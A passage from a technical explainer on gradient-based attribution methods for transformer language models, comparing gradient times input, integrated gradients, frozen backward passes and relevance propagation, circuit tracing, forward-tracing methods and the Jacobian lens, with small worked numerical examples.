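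Liu and colleagues illustrate the Fisher Scope with LLaMA-3.2 3B translating Dante. For "mondo", which has the obvious translation "world", the influence was concentrated on that word. For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the model spread its probability over several wordings, and the influence was distributed across the source phrase. Using an unembedding vector would have explained only one of those wordings, chosen more or less arbitrarily.

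The Temperature Scope is based on writing the logits as Wy = ‖y‖ Wŷ, where ŷ is the direction of y. If ŷ stays fixed, a longer y multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the distribution sharper. Liu and colleagues show that the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, then falls as ‖y‖ rises. For numerical predictions whose probabilities follow a bell curve, the variance is inversely proportional to ‖y‖. The score is the length of the gradient of ‖y‖, so it doesn't measure changes in confidence caused by a change in the direction of y.

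We could ignore the learned factors in the final normalisation earlier, but they matter here. Without them, RMSNorm would give every final state the same length, and the Temperature Scope would be zero at every position. The Temperature Scope reflects how those factors stretch some directions of the state more than others.

The Temperature Scope is well suited to forecasting. Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2 a series of two-digit numbers from a chaotic system and asked for the next one. The model spread its probability over about 20 numbers, so explaining only the logit of the correct one, such as "84", would have left out most of the prediction. The Temperature Scope was highest at earlier stretches of the series that resembled the most recent one, which fits a proposal by other researchers that language models forecast by looking for the closest match in the past. On a random walk, which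 has no real patterns to match, the later part of the series mattered more.

### From a vector to a score

We now return to w and the target vectors gₜ = Jₜᵀw. The usual score is the dot product gₜ · xₜ, known as gradient times input. Deleting a token by setting its embedding to zero changes the embedding by −xₜ, which to first order lowers the logit by gₜ · xₜ. The score therefore estimates what the token contributes compared with a zero vector in its place. A negative score means that, by this estimate, the token lowers the predicted word's logit.

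The length ‖gₜ‖ doesn't involve the embedding directly. It gives the largest effect, per unit of change, that any small change at that position could have. It is never negative, and for this reason Yin and Neubig left it out of their user study. The third option is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which connects the other two:

gₜ · xₜ = ‖gₜ‖ ‖xₜ‖ cos θₜ

In the two-token model, the target vectors are (1.912, 0) and (1.088, 0), and the embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). That gives:

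| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.912 | 0 |
| Length of target vector | 1.912 | 1.088 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 |
| Actual fall in the logit when the token is set to zero | 1.5 | 0 |

The dot product scores the second token correctly but overestimates the first. The length gives the second token more than half the first token's score, although removing the second token doesn't change the logit. This is because the length measures how much the logit could change with a different embedding at that position, rather than what the current token contributes. For example, replacing the second token's embedding with (1, 0) raises the logit from 1.5 to 3.

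Gradient times input is therefore better for finding which words led to "barking". The length is more useful for finding positions where a different word might have changed the outcome. The cosine is the hardest to justify as a contribution score because it discards the size of both vectors, so a token whose target vector is almost zero can still have a cosine of 1.

The cosine explains why the rankings can diverge. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.025 in absolute value. If real embeddings are anywhere near as unaligned with their target vectors, the dot product is a small remainder after many positive and negative terms cancel, and modest errors in the gradient could change its sign. The length involves no such cancellation, which may be one reason it holds up well in some deletion tests, even though it measures something different.

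The same names sometimes refer to different formulas. Yin and Neubig measure a vector's length by summing the absolute values of its entries, but Liu and colleagues use the ordinary Euclidean length. For their gradient-times-input baseline, Liu and colleagues multiply the two vectors entry by entry and take the length of the result instead of its sum. With a target vector of (3, −3) and an embedding of (1, 1), the dot product is 0, but this version gives 4.24. Because a length is never negative, this version can't show that a token counted against the prediction, and its scores don't estimate a change in the logit. Wang and colleagues use the dot product, as do Jantsch and colleagues.

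### Averaging the gradient along a path

Gradient times input overestimates the first token because the slope changes between the full embedding and zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) derives bounds on this error and shows that, where the function is curved, it grows with the square of the size of the change in the input.

The error can also give a score of zero to a token that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0, even though increasing x from 0 raised the output to 1. The attention path has the same problem when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token.

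Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole distance. It needs a baseline, a set of embeddings x′ that stands for the absence of input. All the embeddings move together in a straight line from the baseline to the actual prompt. If gₜ(α) is the target vector computed at a fraction α of the way, the score is

IGₜ = (xₜ − xₜ′) · ∫₀¹ gₜ(α) dα

For the two-token model with a baseline of zeros, the embeddings along the path are (α, 0) and (0, α). The first entry of the first token's target vector is 1 at the start of the path, 1.523 halfway and 1.912 at the end. Its average is exactly 1.5, which is the first token's score. The second entry of the second token's target vector is always 0, so the second token scores 0. Both scores match the effects of deleting the tokens.

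The match with deletion is partly luck, because only one token affects the logit along the path here. The method does guarantee completeness, meaning that the scores always add up to the logit at the prompt minus the logit at the baseline. Gradient times input doesn't guarantee this, as the 1.912 shows, though freezing parts of the backward pass can restore completeness.

Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective, but they also argue that integrated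 gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under other sets of conditions.

We approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the scores' total within 5% of the right value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and using more points if it is off. In the two-token model, 20 points give the first token a score of 1.523. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured for a short prompt, 20 points would take about 2 seconds and 300 points about half a minute,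 unless the passes ran in parallel.

The choice of baseline is a bigger difficulty. Suppose we replace the zeros in the two-token model with the average of the two embeddings, (0.5, 0.5), at both positions. The logit at this baseline is 1.5, the same as for the actual prompt, so the scores must add up to 0. The first token gets 0.75 and the second gets −0.75. The second token now counts as evidence against the word, even though the model and prompt are the same. Both sets of scores are correct, but each measures what the tokens add relative to a different baseline.

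Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zeros for text because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they note that a zero vector isn't a valid input. Liu and colleagues found that this baseline causes problems in a modern language model when they traced the gradient along the path for the "Columbia" example. Near the baseline, the gradient was concentrated on the first few positions, which they attribute to attention sinks (early tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning). Further along, words like "and" often scored highest. The gradients near the baseline were also large, so they dominated the average and obscured "Columbia". Normalisation probably enlarges these gradients, since dividing a small state by its size magnifies any change to it.

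This diagnosis comes from one prompt. Liu and colleagues also scored each token by the length of its integrated-gradient vector, so their scores don't add up to the logit difference. In their deletion tests, integrated gradients did best in one of twelve settings. Ferrando and colleagues cite a proof that, in realistic settings, integrated gradients can be unreliable for predicting how a model would respond to changed inputs. We should at least try a second baseline and see whether the ranking changes.

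### Reading a target vector as words

A target vector has as many entries as an embedding, so we can compare it with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary and not only the one in the prompt. If eₖ is the embedding of word k, then

gₜ · (eₖ − xₜ)

estimates how much the logit would change if word k replaced the token at position t. Sorting the vocabulary by this number gives a list of the words that would most favour "barking" at that position. For GPT-2 the calculation takes about 80 million multiplications per position, and no further passes through the model.

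These estimates again use a local slope to predict large changes. In the two-token model, replacing the second token with a copy of the first raises the logit by 1.5, but its target vector predicts an increase of 1.088. In a real model, the words at the top of the list have the most extreme predictions, so their estimates are also likely to be the least accurate. It's best to treat the list as a set of candidates and run the model on them.

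We can also multiply the carried vector by the output matrix, as the logit lens does with ordinary states. This shows which unembedding vectors it resembles, and makes most sense while the vector is still close to the output. At the embeddings, the product estimates the effects of token replacements only if the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does.

In 2024, Katz and colleagues applied the output matrix to carried vectors throughout the network to understand how training stores a new fact. They believed they were the first to do this with a language model's gradients. In one example, they gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Obama grew up in", set "Paris" as the correct continuation, ran one backward pass from the training loss, and decoded the carried vector at each position and layer. Because the correct token has a negative weight in the loss gradient, they looked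 at the word with the lowest score instead of the highest. In most layers that word was "Paris", and related words such as "Macron" also appeared.

Part of this result follows from the architecture, because the residual copy of the starting vector at the last position should decode to the target word unless the layers' contributions outweigh it. The other positions are more informative because their vectors have come through attention. Katz and colleagues found that in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the target also tended to be among the lowest-scoring words at these positions, though less consistently than at the last one.

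Katz and colleagues also measured the lengths of the carried vectors in GPT-2 XL. Most were close to zero, except at the tokens of the prompt's subject (such as "Obama") in the early layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. The decoded words became harder to interpret in the first few layers. They suggest that some of the vectors there were simply very short, and leave open whether gradients in early layers use the same coordinates as the output.

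One way to test whether the target word's direction matters inside the network is to edit facts without a backward pass, by changing one feed-forward layer's output weights so that the prompt's last token pushes the residual stream towards the new answer's unembedding vector. In 1,000 trials on GPT-2 XL, this produced the new answer 99.4% of the time, the same rate as ROME, an established editing method. On paraphrases of the prompt, it succeeded 41.6% of the time, against 71.9% for ROME. So a word's unembedding vector can steer the output from a well-chosen intermediate layer, but much of the effect depended on the prompt's original wording.

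## Freezing parts of the backward pass

A gradient can be exact for small changes and still produce scores unrelated to the size of the logit. The final normalisation is the simplest case. In the earlier example with h = (3, 4), RMSNorm and w = (1, 0), the logit was 0.849 and the carried vector was (0.181, −0.136). Its dot product with h is 3 × 0.181 − 4 × 0.136, which is 0 apart from rounding. Gradient times input, applied to the entries of h, therefore accounts for none of the logit.

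The gradient is correct, because lengthening h doesn't change the normalised state, but it doesn't explain the logit of 0.849. The usual remedy is to treat the normalisation factor r as a constant in the backward pass, fixed at 3.54, its value on this prompt. The carried vector is then w/r = (0.283, 0), and its dot product with h is 0.849, the whole logit.

A frozen backward pass treats quantities like r as constants. This changes the derivatives but not the model's output. In PyTorch, a common neural network library, freezing takes one extra call to `detach` for each quantity.

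Freezing also has a drawback when h comes from more than one token. Suppose one token supplied (3, 0) and another (0, 4).

| | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| The same with r frozen | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Actual fall in the logit when the token's part is removed | 0.849 | −0.566 | |

The frozen pass scores the first token exactly right, while the gradient's score for it is well off. Removing the second token raises the logit to 1.414, because the normalised state has a fixed size and the first token's part now fills all of it. The gradient comes close to predicting this rise, but the frozen pass assigns the second token no effect.

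The same cancellation affects scores at the input of a full transformer. The gradient-times-input scores of all the tokens add up to the rate at which the logit changes as every embedding grows by the same factor. A modern transformer normalises the input to its first attention layer, so making every embedding 1% longer doesn't change what that layer adds to the residual stream. The total therefore mostly reflects the size of the embeddings relative to what the layers add to them, and it may not be close to the logit.

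Real normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, so the cancellation isn't quite complete. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives the share of the output that is lost as the variance divided by the variance plus ε. With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of one millionth, almost all of the output is lost. This result comes from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which named attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable.

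### What can be held constant

| Part of the model | What the frozen pass treats as constant | What then adds up | What the scores leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The factor r | The normalised state, over the pieces of the original state | Tokens that dilute the others by enlarging the state |
| Attention | The attention weights | Each head's output, over the tokens it read | Tokens that determined where the head attended |
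| Activation function | The gate | Each neuron's output, over its inputs | Inputs that opened or closed the neuron |

In the two-token model, dropping the attention path gives scores of 1.5 and 0, which add up to the logit of 1.5.

Many models use an activation function called Swish, which multiplies a neuron's input s by a gate σ(s) that rises from 0 to 1 as s increases. At s = 1, the output is 0.731 but the slope is 0.928, so slope times input overstates the output by about a quarter. If we freeze the gate, treating it as a constant in the backward pass, the slope becomes 0.731 and slope times input equals the output. However, the frozen slope can have the wrong sign. At s = −2 it is 0.119, while the true slope is −0.091, meaning that a slightly higher input would make the output more negative.

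Llama and similar models multiply two numbers, a gate and a content value, both computed from the state. If the gate is 2 and the content is 3, their product is 6. Gradient times input gives each factor 6, for a total of 12. Freezing the gate gives all 6 to the content, while the half rule gives each factor 3. Under both of these last two methods the credit adds up to 6, although setting either factor to zero would remove the whole 6. As with integrated gradients, completeness alone doesn't determine how to divide the credit.

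With all three kinds of quantity frozen, the whole model becomes a linear function of its embeddings for this one prompt. If Jₜ⁺ is the frozen Jacobian at position t, then

y = Σₜ Jₜ⁺ xₜ

z = Σₜ gₜ⁺ · xₜ, with gₜ⁺ = (Jₜ⁺)ᵀ w

Each token's score is the dot product of its embedding with its frozen target vector. The scores add up to the logit only if the layers have no biases (constants that a layer adds regardless of its input). GPT-2 has many biases, and their contribution to the logit is not included in any token's score.

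Position information causes a similar gap. The scores omit the contribution of GPT-2's position vectors unless xₜ includes them. *Revisiting LRP* criticises existing methods for ignoring position, which prevents their scores from adding up to the correct total. Many newer models instead encode position in the queries and keys. In those models the scores can add up to the correct total and still ignore position, because freezing the attention weights removes the only path through which position affects the output.

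### How exactly the frozen map rebuilds the output

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) tested the first of these equations on several families of open models. Golden froze the normalisation factors, attention weights and gates, computed the Jacobian for each input token, multiplied it by the token's embedding and added up the results. The sum matched the model's final state with a relative error of about one part in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit. A workshop version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used 64-bit arithmetic on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reduced the error to below 10⁻¹³. The ordinary Jacobian, computed with nothing frozen, didn't come close to reproducing the output.

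The precision follows from the algebra. Swish(s) is s times its gate, so multiplying s by the frozen gate must return the same number. Freezing s instead would give the same product. A small reconstruction error is therefore a good check that the code freezes everything it should, but it gives no reason to prefer one way of freezing over another. Golden also says that the match holds only at the exact input and fails even for nearby inputs.

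He then decomposed the frozen Jacobians using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. A few pieces accounted for nearly all of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most", and the strongest output directions decoded to candidates for the next word, such as "most" and "first". The strongest input directions decoded to words in the prompt, including "bridge" and "Marin", and to other words with no clear connection to it.

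Carrying w back through such a matrix gives a mixture of its input directions, weighted by their strengths and by how well w matches the corresponding output directions. If one or two pieces dominate, the frozen target vectors for "most" and "first" at a given position are likely to point in similar or opposite directions. A contrastive starting vector would then be better for telling the two words apart.

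Computing the full frozen Jacobians took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B, but token scores don't require them.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) ends up with nearly the same calculation, but it carries back amounts of credit, called relevance, instead of derivatives. It starts with the logit, and each layer passes back all the relevance it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output. If an output of 6 is the sum of 4 and 2, and it has a relevance of 3, the inputs receive 2 and 1. Because this rule divides by the output, LRP adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

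In LRP, normalisation and activation functions pass relevance back unchanged, which amounts to freezing r and the gate. The linear rule without its small constant is equivalent to gradient times input. Most of LRP for transformers is therefore equivalent to a frozen backward pass. However, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied the special rules only inside the attention blocks, not to the feed-forward activation functions.

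Attention is where the methods part ways. *XAI for Transformers* froze the attention weights, an approach that later papers call CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues object that queries and keys then receive no relevance, so the explanation can't cover the choice of where to attend. Their method splits the relevance of each weight-times-value product equally between the two factors. It then carries the weights' half back through the softmax. If Rⱼ is the relevance of the weight on position j, the score behind that weight receives

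sⱼ (Rⱼ − aⱼ Σₖ Rₖ)

A softmax produces equal weights even when all its scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't depend on the input. AttnLRP drops the relevance for that part, so its total relevance can fall short of the logit. In an example with Llama 2, two rules that instead forced the softmax to pass on all its relevance produced values of around 10¹⁵, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

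Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 7B with 4,000 samples from each of two datasets. They removed tokens in order of score, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
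| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Normalisation, attention and gates all frozen (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| The same, with AttnLRP's rule for attention | 2.09 | 9.49 |
| AttnLRP's rules for both attention and gates | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Freezing everything works much better than the plain gradient and still takes only one backward pass. In the last two rows, letting some relevance through attention and gates improves the results further, which suggests that freezing them discards useful information. The gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP was largest in Mixtral 8x7b, which sends each token to a selection of feed-forward networks. The highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer for 96% of questions with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, which has simpler feed-forward layers, the figures were 94% and about 90%.

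*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result, obtained by removing one token at a time. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older and smaller transformer, to classify sentences and film reviews, then correlated each method's scores with the actual effects of single deletions. On the sentences, frozen attention reached a correlation of 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the film reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Bypassing the softmax helped mostly in the middle and later layers.

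However, AttnLRP did slightly better on their removal curves for the sentences. So the ranking of the two methods can depend on whether one removes a single token or many, even with the same model and data. Results from a small classifier may also not carry over to next-token prediction.

You et al. have a more basic objection to splitting relevance equally, which is that the result depends on the order of multiplication. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive relevance of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The product is the same either way, and setting any one of the numbers to zero loses all 24. In a small image classifier with a simplified form of attention, two mathematically identical versions of the network gave AttnLRP scores that correlated at only 0.79, whereas the exact gradient is the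 same for both versions.

### Does freezing predict interventions better?

In one careful comparison, a frozen backward pass predicted the effects of a change much better than the true gradient did, even though only the true gradient is the correct derivative.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) builds on activation patching, an experiment that takes an internal vector from one prompt, inserts it into the model's run on another and measures the change in output. Patching components one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect with a gradient, by taking the dot product of the carried vector and the difference between the two prompts' internal vectors. RelP keeps this formula but takes the carried vector from a frozen pass.

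They used 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to work out who received something, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". The two prompts in each pair have the names swapped. The table gives each method's correlation with the true patching effects, first for the gradient and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
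| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The main result is the jump from 0.01 to 0.96. But on the largest model tested (the last row), RelP was still not very accurate, though it was better than the gradient.

Freezing r gives the wrong derivative but works better, probably partly because patching makes large changes that leave the size of the state roughly the same. Suppose h changes from (3, 4) to (5, 0), which has the same length. The logit rises by 0.566. The frozen vector (0.283, 0) predicts exactly that, since r is the same before and after. The true gradient predicts 0.905, because its correction for the changing size is right for a tiny step but badly wrong over a long one. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues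 cite earlier work with a similar diagnosis, which attributed the problem to large activations in the residual stream together with LayerNorm.

In all of these tests, RelP froze the normalisation factors and the gates, with the half rule for Qwen2 and Gemma2, but didn't freeze the attention weights. The results are good evidence for those choices, but not evidence for or against freezing attention. They also cover only internal components on a single, highly regular task. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test scores for input tokens.

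### Circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a frozen backward pass to diagram how a model reached its prediction on one prompt. It first replaces the model's feed-forward parts with a trained substitute consisting of a very large number of units called features. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. An error term makes up the difference between the substitute and the original on that prompt. The method then holds the attention weights and normalisation factors constant.

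Ameisen and colleagues take the unembedding vector of a likely next token and subtract the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary. They carry the result back through the frozen attention and normalisation, but not through any of the features. This vector's dot product with the vector that an active feature wrote to the residual stream is that feature's direct contribution to the logit, and its dot product with an input token's embedding is that token's direct contribution. To find out what activated each active feature, they repeat the procedure starting from the vector through which that feature reads the residual stream.

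For the dog prompt, such a diagram might show a weak direct link from "dog" to "barking" and a stronger one that passes through features for animals and their sounds. A frozen target vector combines the two into one score. The diagram separates them but requires training the substitute first. The method also can't trace where an error term came from, so credit that reaches one stops there, and some of the logit is never attributed to a token.

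Freezing attention limits these diagrams too. They show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to the token it came from, which Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge can be the interesting part of the computation.

### Counting forwards instead

Some related methods start from the input end. The final state is the sum of the last token's embedding and everything the layers added, so with r frozen, the logit is the sum of these terms' dot products with w. Computing them requires no backward pass. The dot products measure how much each head or feed-forward part contributed directly, but not which prompt tokens led to that contribution.

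ALTI-Logit, which Javier Ferrando and colleagues published in 2023, fills this gap by tracing the input tokens up through the layers. At each layer, it estimates what share of every position's state came from each position in the layer below, and it combines these shares across layers. It then uses the combined shares to divide each direct contribution to the logit among the input tokens.

Unlike a frozen backward pass, ALTI-Logit bases each token's share on the size of its part of a state, regardless of the direction that later layers use. Suppose an intermediate state of (3, 2) consists of (3, 0) from one token and (0, 2) from another. ALTI measures size as the sum of absolute entries. It compares the state's size with and without each part, and gives the tokens shares of 60% and 40%. If a later head copies this state to the output and w = (1, 0), the logit is 3, ignoring normalisation.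 ALTI-Logit credits the tokens with 1.8 and 1.2. A frozen backward pass credits them with 3 and 0, which are the amounts the logit would fall if we removed each token's part.

The backward pass has the advantage here because it accounts for how the logit depends on the state. But the forward shares are the same for every output word, so they need to be calculated only once, and they can't become huge when large positive and negative parts cancel. Information Flow Routes, a method related to ALTI-Logit, gives scores that don't depend on the predicted word at all.

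### Contribution and causal effect

A frozen pass describes how the numbers the model computed add up to the logit. Changing a token wouldn't necessarily change the logit by that token's score, because the token might also have shifted the attention weights or closed a gate, and freezing removes those effects. The *RelP* results weaken this objection for normalisation and gates, but we still need separate evidence for attention.

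*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) treats attention and feed-forward parts as the same operation, in which each component selects from a set of stored values and adds up the selected ones. Its method, UNPACK, fixes the selections at the strengths they had on the prompt and passes credit backwards through the resulting graph. Queries and keys still receive credit. At each head, one third goes to whatever built the query, one third to the key and one third to the value. The equal split is a convention, much like the half rule.

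The graph gives a strength for the connection between any two components. To test these strengths, Chen and colleagues removed a component's output from the input of every later attention part, or of every later feed-forward part, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between strength and damage ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These correlations are high, but they describe components averaged over 1,000 sentences, not their effect on a particular predicted word, so they don't validate the token scores.

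Chen and colleagues ran a removal test on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small. UNPACK scored highest at 0.085, while AttnLRP scored 0.066, frozen attention 0.049 and random rankings close to zero. Information Flow Routes scored 0.084 even though it ignores which word the model predicted, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a method has explained a particular prediction, such as "barking".

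Their most useful finding comes from the prompt about Alice and Bob. Earlier research had established by intervention that GPT-2 small answers "Alice" partly because the second "Bob" triggers heads that suppress the repeated name. These heads act on the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. Freezing the attention weights hides that step. Chen and colleagues measured how much credit the second "Bob" received for predicting "Bob" over "Alice", as a percentage of all positive credit. For comparison, they measured the credit that the third name received for predicting itself in prompts with three different names, where nothing suppresses it.

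| Method | Third name, no repetition | Second mention of a repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Attention frozen (CP-LRP) | 73.9% | 26.2% |
| AttnLRP | 54.5% | 2.1% |
| UNPACK | 23.9% | 7.3% |

All three methods detect some suppression. But with attention frozen, the second "Bob" still looks like substantial evidence for "Bob", even though its known role in the model is largely to suppress that prediction. There is no known ground truth for how large these percentages should be, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that the method with the biggest drop is the best.

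The same task also shows that a component can contribute a lot without mattering to the task. Components in GPT-2's first layer received high credit whether or not a name was repeated, but the components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier interventions had identified appeared in the graph 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name was repeated. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer components to a bias term, which contributes similarly to every prediction. They could distinguish these components from the task-specific ones only because they had matching prompts without the repetition, and many real prompts have no obvious match.

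For a single prompt, it takes little compute to run the backward pass twice as a precaution, freezing the normalisation factors and gates both times but the attention weights only once. The difference between a token's two scores is, to first order, what it contributes by influencing where the model attends. In the two-token model, this difference is 0.412 for the first token and 0 for the second. If a token's difference is large, we shouldn't rely only on its score with frozen attention weights.

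Freezing attention seems to matter less for the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a variant that holds the attention weights constant while computing each Jacobian, and the qualitative results did not change. This variant uses ordinary derivatives everywhere else, whereas the later J++-lens uses relevance propagation. Both average over many prompts, so the attention path's effects may partly cancel when different prompts shift the attention weights in different directions.

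## Averaging over many prompts, and the relation to the logit lens

The target vectors for "barking" are specific to one prompt, whereas the Jacobian lens uses the same vectors for every prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the lens as a way to find concepts that a model could put into words, now or later, whether or not it does.

For a given layer, let h be the residual stream at position t, and let h′ be the last residual stream at position t or any later position. The lens uses the matrix

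J̄ = average of ∂h′/∂h

where the average runs over the positions t, the positions from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. A vocabulary token with unembedding vector w then has the lens vector J̄ᵀw at that layer. To read a state, we take its dot product with every lens vector and sort the vocabulary by the result. Since

(J̄ᵀw) · h = w · (J̄h)

it is quicker to multiply the state by J̄ once and apply the output matrix as usual:

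lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J̄h))

The final normalisation divides all the scores by the same number, which doesn't affect their order, but it also applies learned factors that do. *U-Space* therefore multiplies each entry of w by the corresponding factor before carrying the result back.

### Fitting the average

For each prompt, fitting takes one forward pass and then one backward pass per entry of the final state. Each backward pass starts from a gradient that is 1 in a single entry and 0 in the others, at every position. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the gradient at position t is the sum of the effects that the state there has on the chosen entry at position t and all later positions. Each backward pass gives one row of each layer's matrix.

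*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that the published code keeps this sum, where the formula averages over the later positions. If the average counts every pair of positions equally, the two differ only in scale. A prompt of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs, or 64.5 per starting position, so the sum is 64.5 times the average, and the final normalisation removes this factor. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because they act as attention sinks.

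The GPT-2 model with 1,600 entries would need 1.6 million backward passes for 1,000 prompts. At the 0.027 seconds per pass that Liu and colleagues measured on a short prompt, these would take about 12 hours, or less if run in batches. They are needed only once per model, and far fewer prompts may be enough. On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on 10 prompts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and that more prompts improved it modestly.

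Random projections reduce the number of passes. Let r be a vector whose entries are each 1 or −1 at random. Carrying r back gives Jᵀr, and from this we can form the matrix

r (Jᵀr)ᵀ = (r rᵀ) J

The average of r rᵀ over many random vectors r is the identity, so the average of these matrices is J. For vectors with two entries, averaging over just (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives the identity exactly. *jspace-lenses*, a set of ready-made lenses for two open models, uses 32 projections for Llama 3.1 8B, whose states have 4,096 entries. This takes 128 times fewer backward passes per prompt than running one for each entry.

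The resulting estimate is somewhat noisy. If the true Jacobian were the identity and each of the 1,000 prompts got 32 fresh vectors, an estimated lens vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.94 with the true one. This seems acceptable for ranking words, but I wouldn't rely on it for small differences between two lens vectors.

### From the Jacobian lens to the logit lens

If we replace J̄ with the identity matrix, the lens vector J̄ᵀw becomes w, and the reading becomes softmax(W norm(h)), which is the logit lens.

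The logit lens keeps only the path that skips every remaining layer. The Jacobian lens adds the average of all the other paths, including those that run through attention to later positions. The two lenses give almost the same readings near the output, where few layers remain.

The model in Section 1's example rotates its vectors the same way on every prompt, so the average Jacobian would equal that rotation, and the Jacobian lens would decode the states correctly where the logit lens fails. In a real transformer, the Jacobian depends on the prompt, so the average represents it less accurately.

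### What happened here and what tends to happen

The two-token model shows how far an average can be from the individual cases. On the original prompt, the first token's target vector was (1.912, 0), with 1.5 from the value path and 0.412 from the attention path. Swapping the two tokens lowers the first position's attention weight to 0.25 and changes its target vector to (0.088, 0), with 0.5 from the value path and −0.412 from the attention path.

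The average of the two target vectors is (1, 0). The attention path's contributions cancel out, so the average describes both prompts poorly and would be the wrong vector for finding which token produced the logit of 1.5. But it correctly shows that raising the first entry at this position tends to raise the logit.

Such a tendency is useful for reading a state whose content may never appear in the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top lens reading at several layers was "orange". A target vector for the next token would not have revealed this, because the next token was the rest of "crookedly".

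A reading like this doesn't tell us which prompt words the concept came from. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* similarly classes the lens as a tool for finding a model's variables, not for working out how the model computes them. We can estimate which words matter by combining the two methods. If the lens ranks "animal" highly at some middle layer of the dog prompt, we can start with the lens vector for "animal" at that layer and carry it back to the embeddings on this prompt alone. The resulting target vectors are the gradient of the lens score for "animal", so their dot products with the embeddings estimate how much each word contributed to that score.

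### A fixed table of token effects

At the input layer, the state at a position is the token's embedding. If e is the embedding of an input token and J̄₀ is the average Jacobian from the embeddings, then

(J̄₀ᵀw) · e

is a single number for each pair of an input token and an output token. For GPT-2's vocabulary, these numbers form a table with about 2.5 billion entries. The entry for "dog" and "barking" estimates how much "dog" tends to raise the logit of "barking" at its own position or later, compared with a zero vector. With the identity in place of J̄₀, the table would contain the direct comparisons of embeddings and unembedding vectors that Section 1 rejected.

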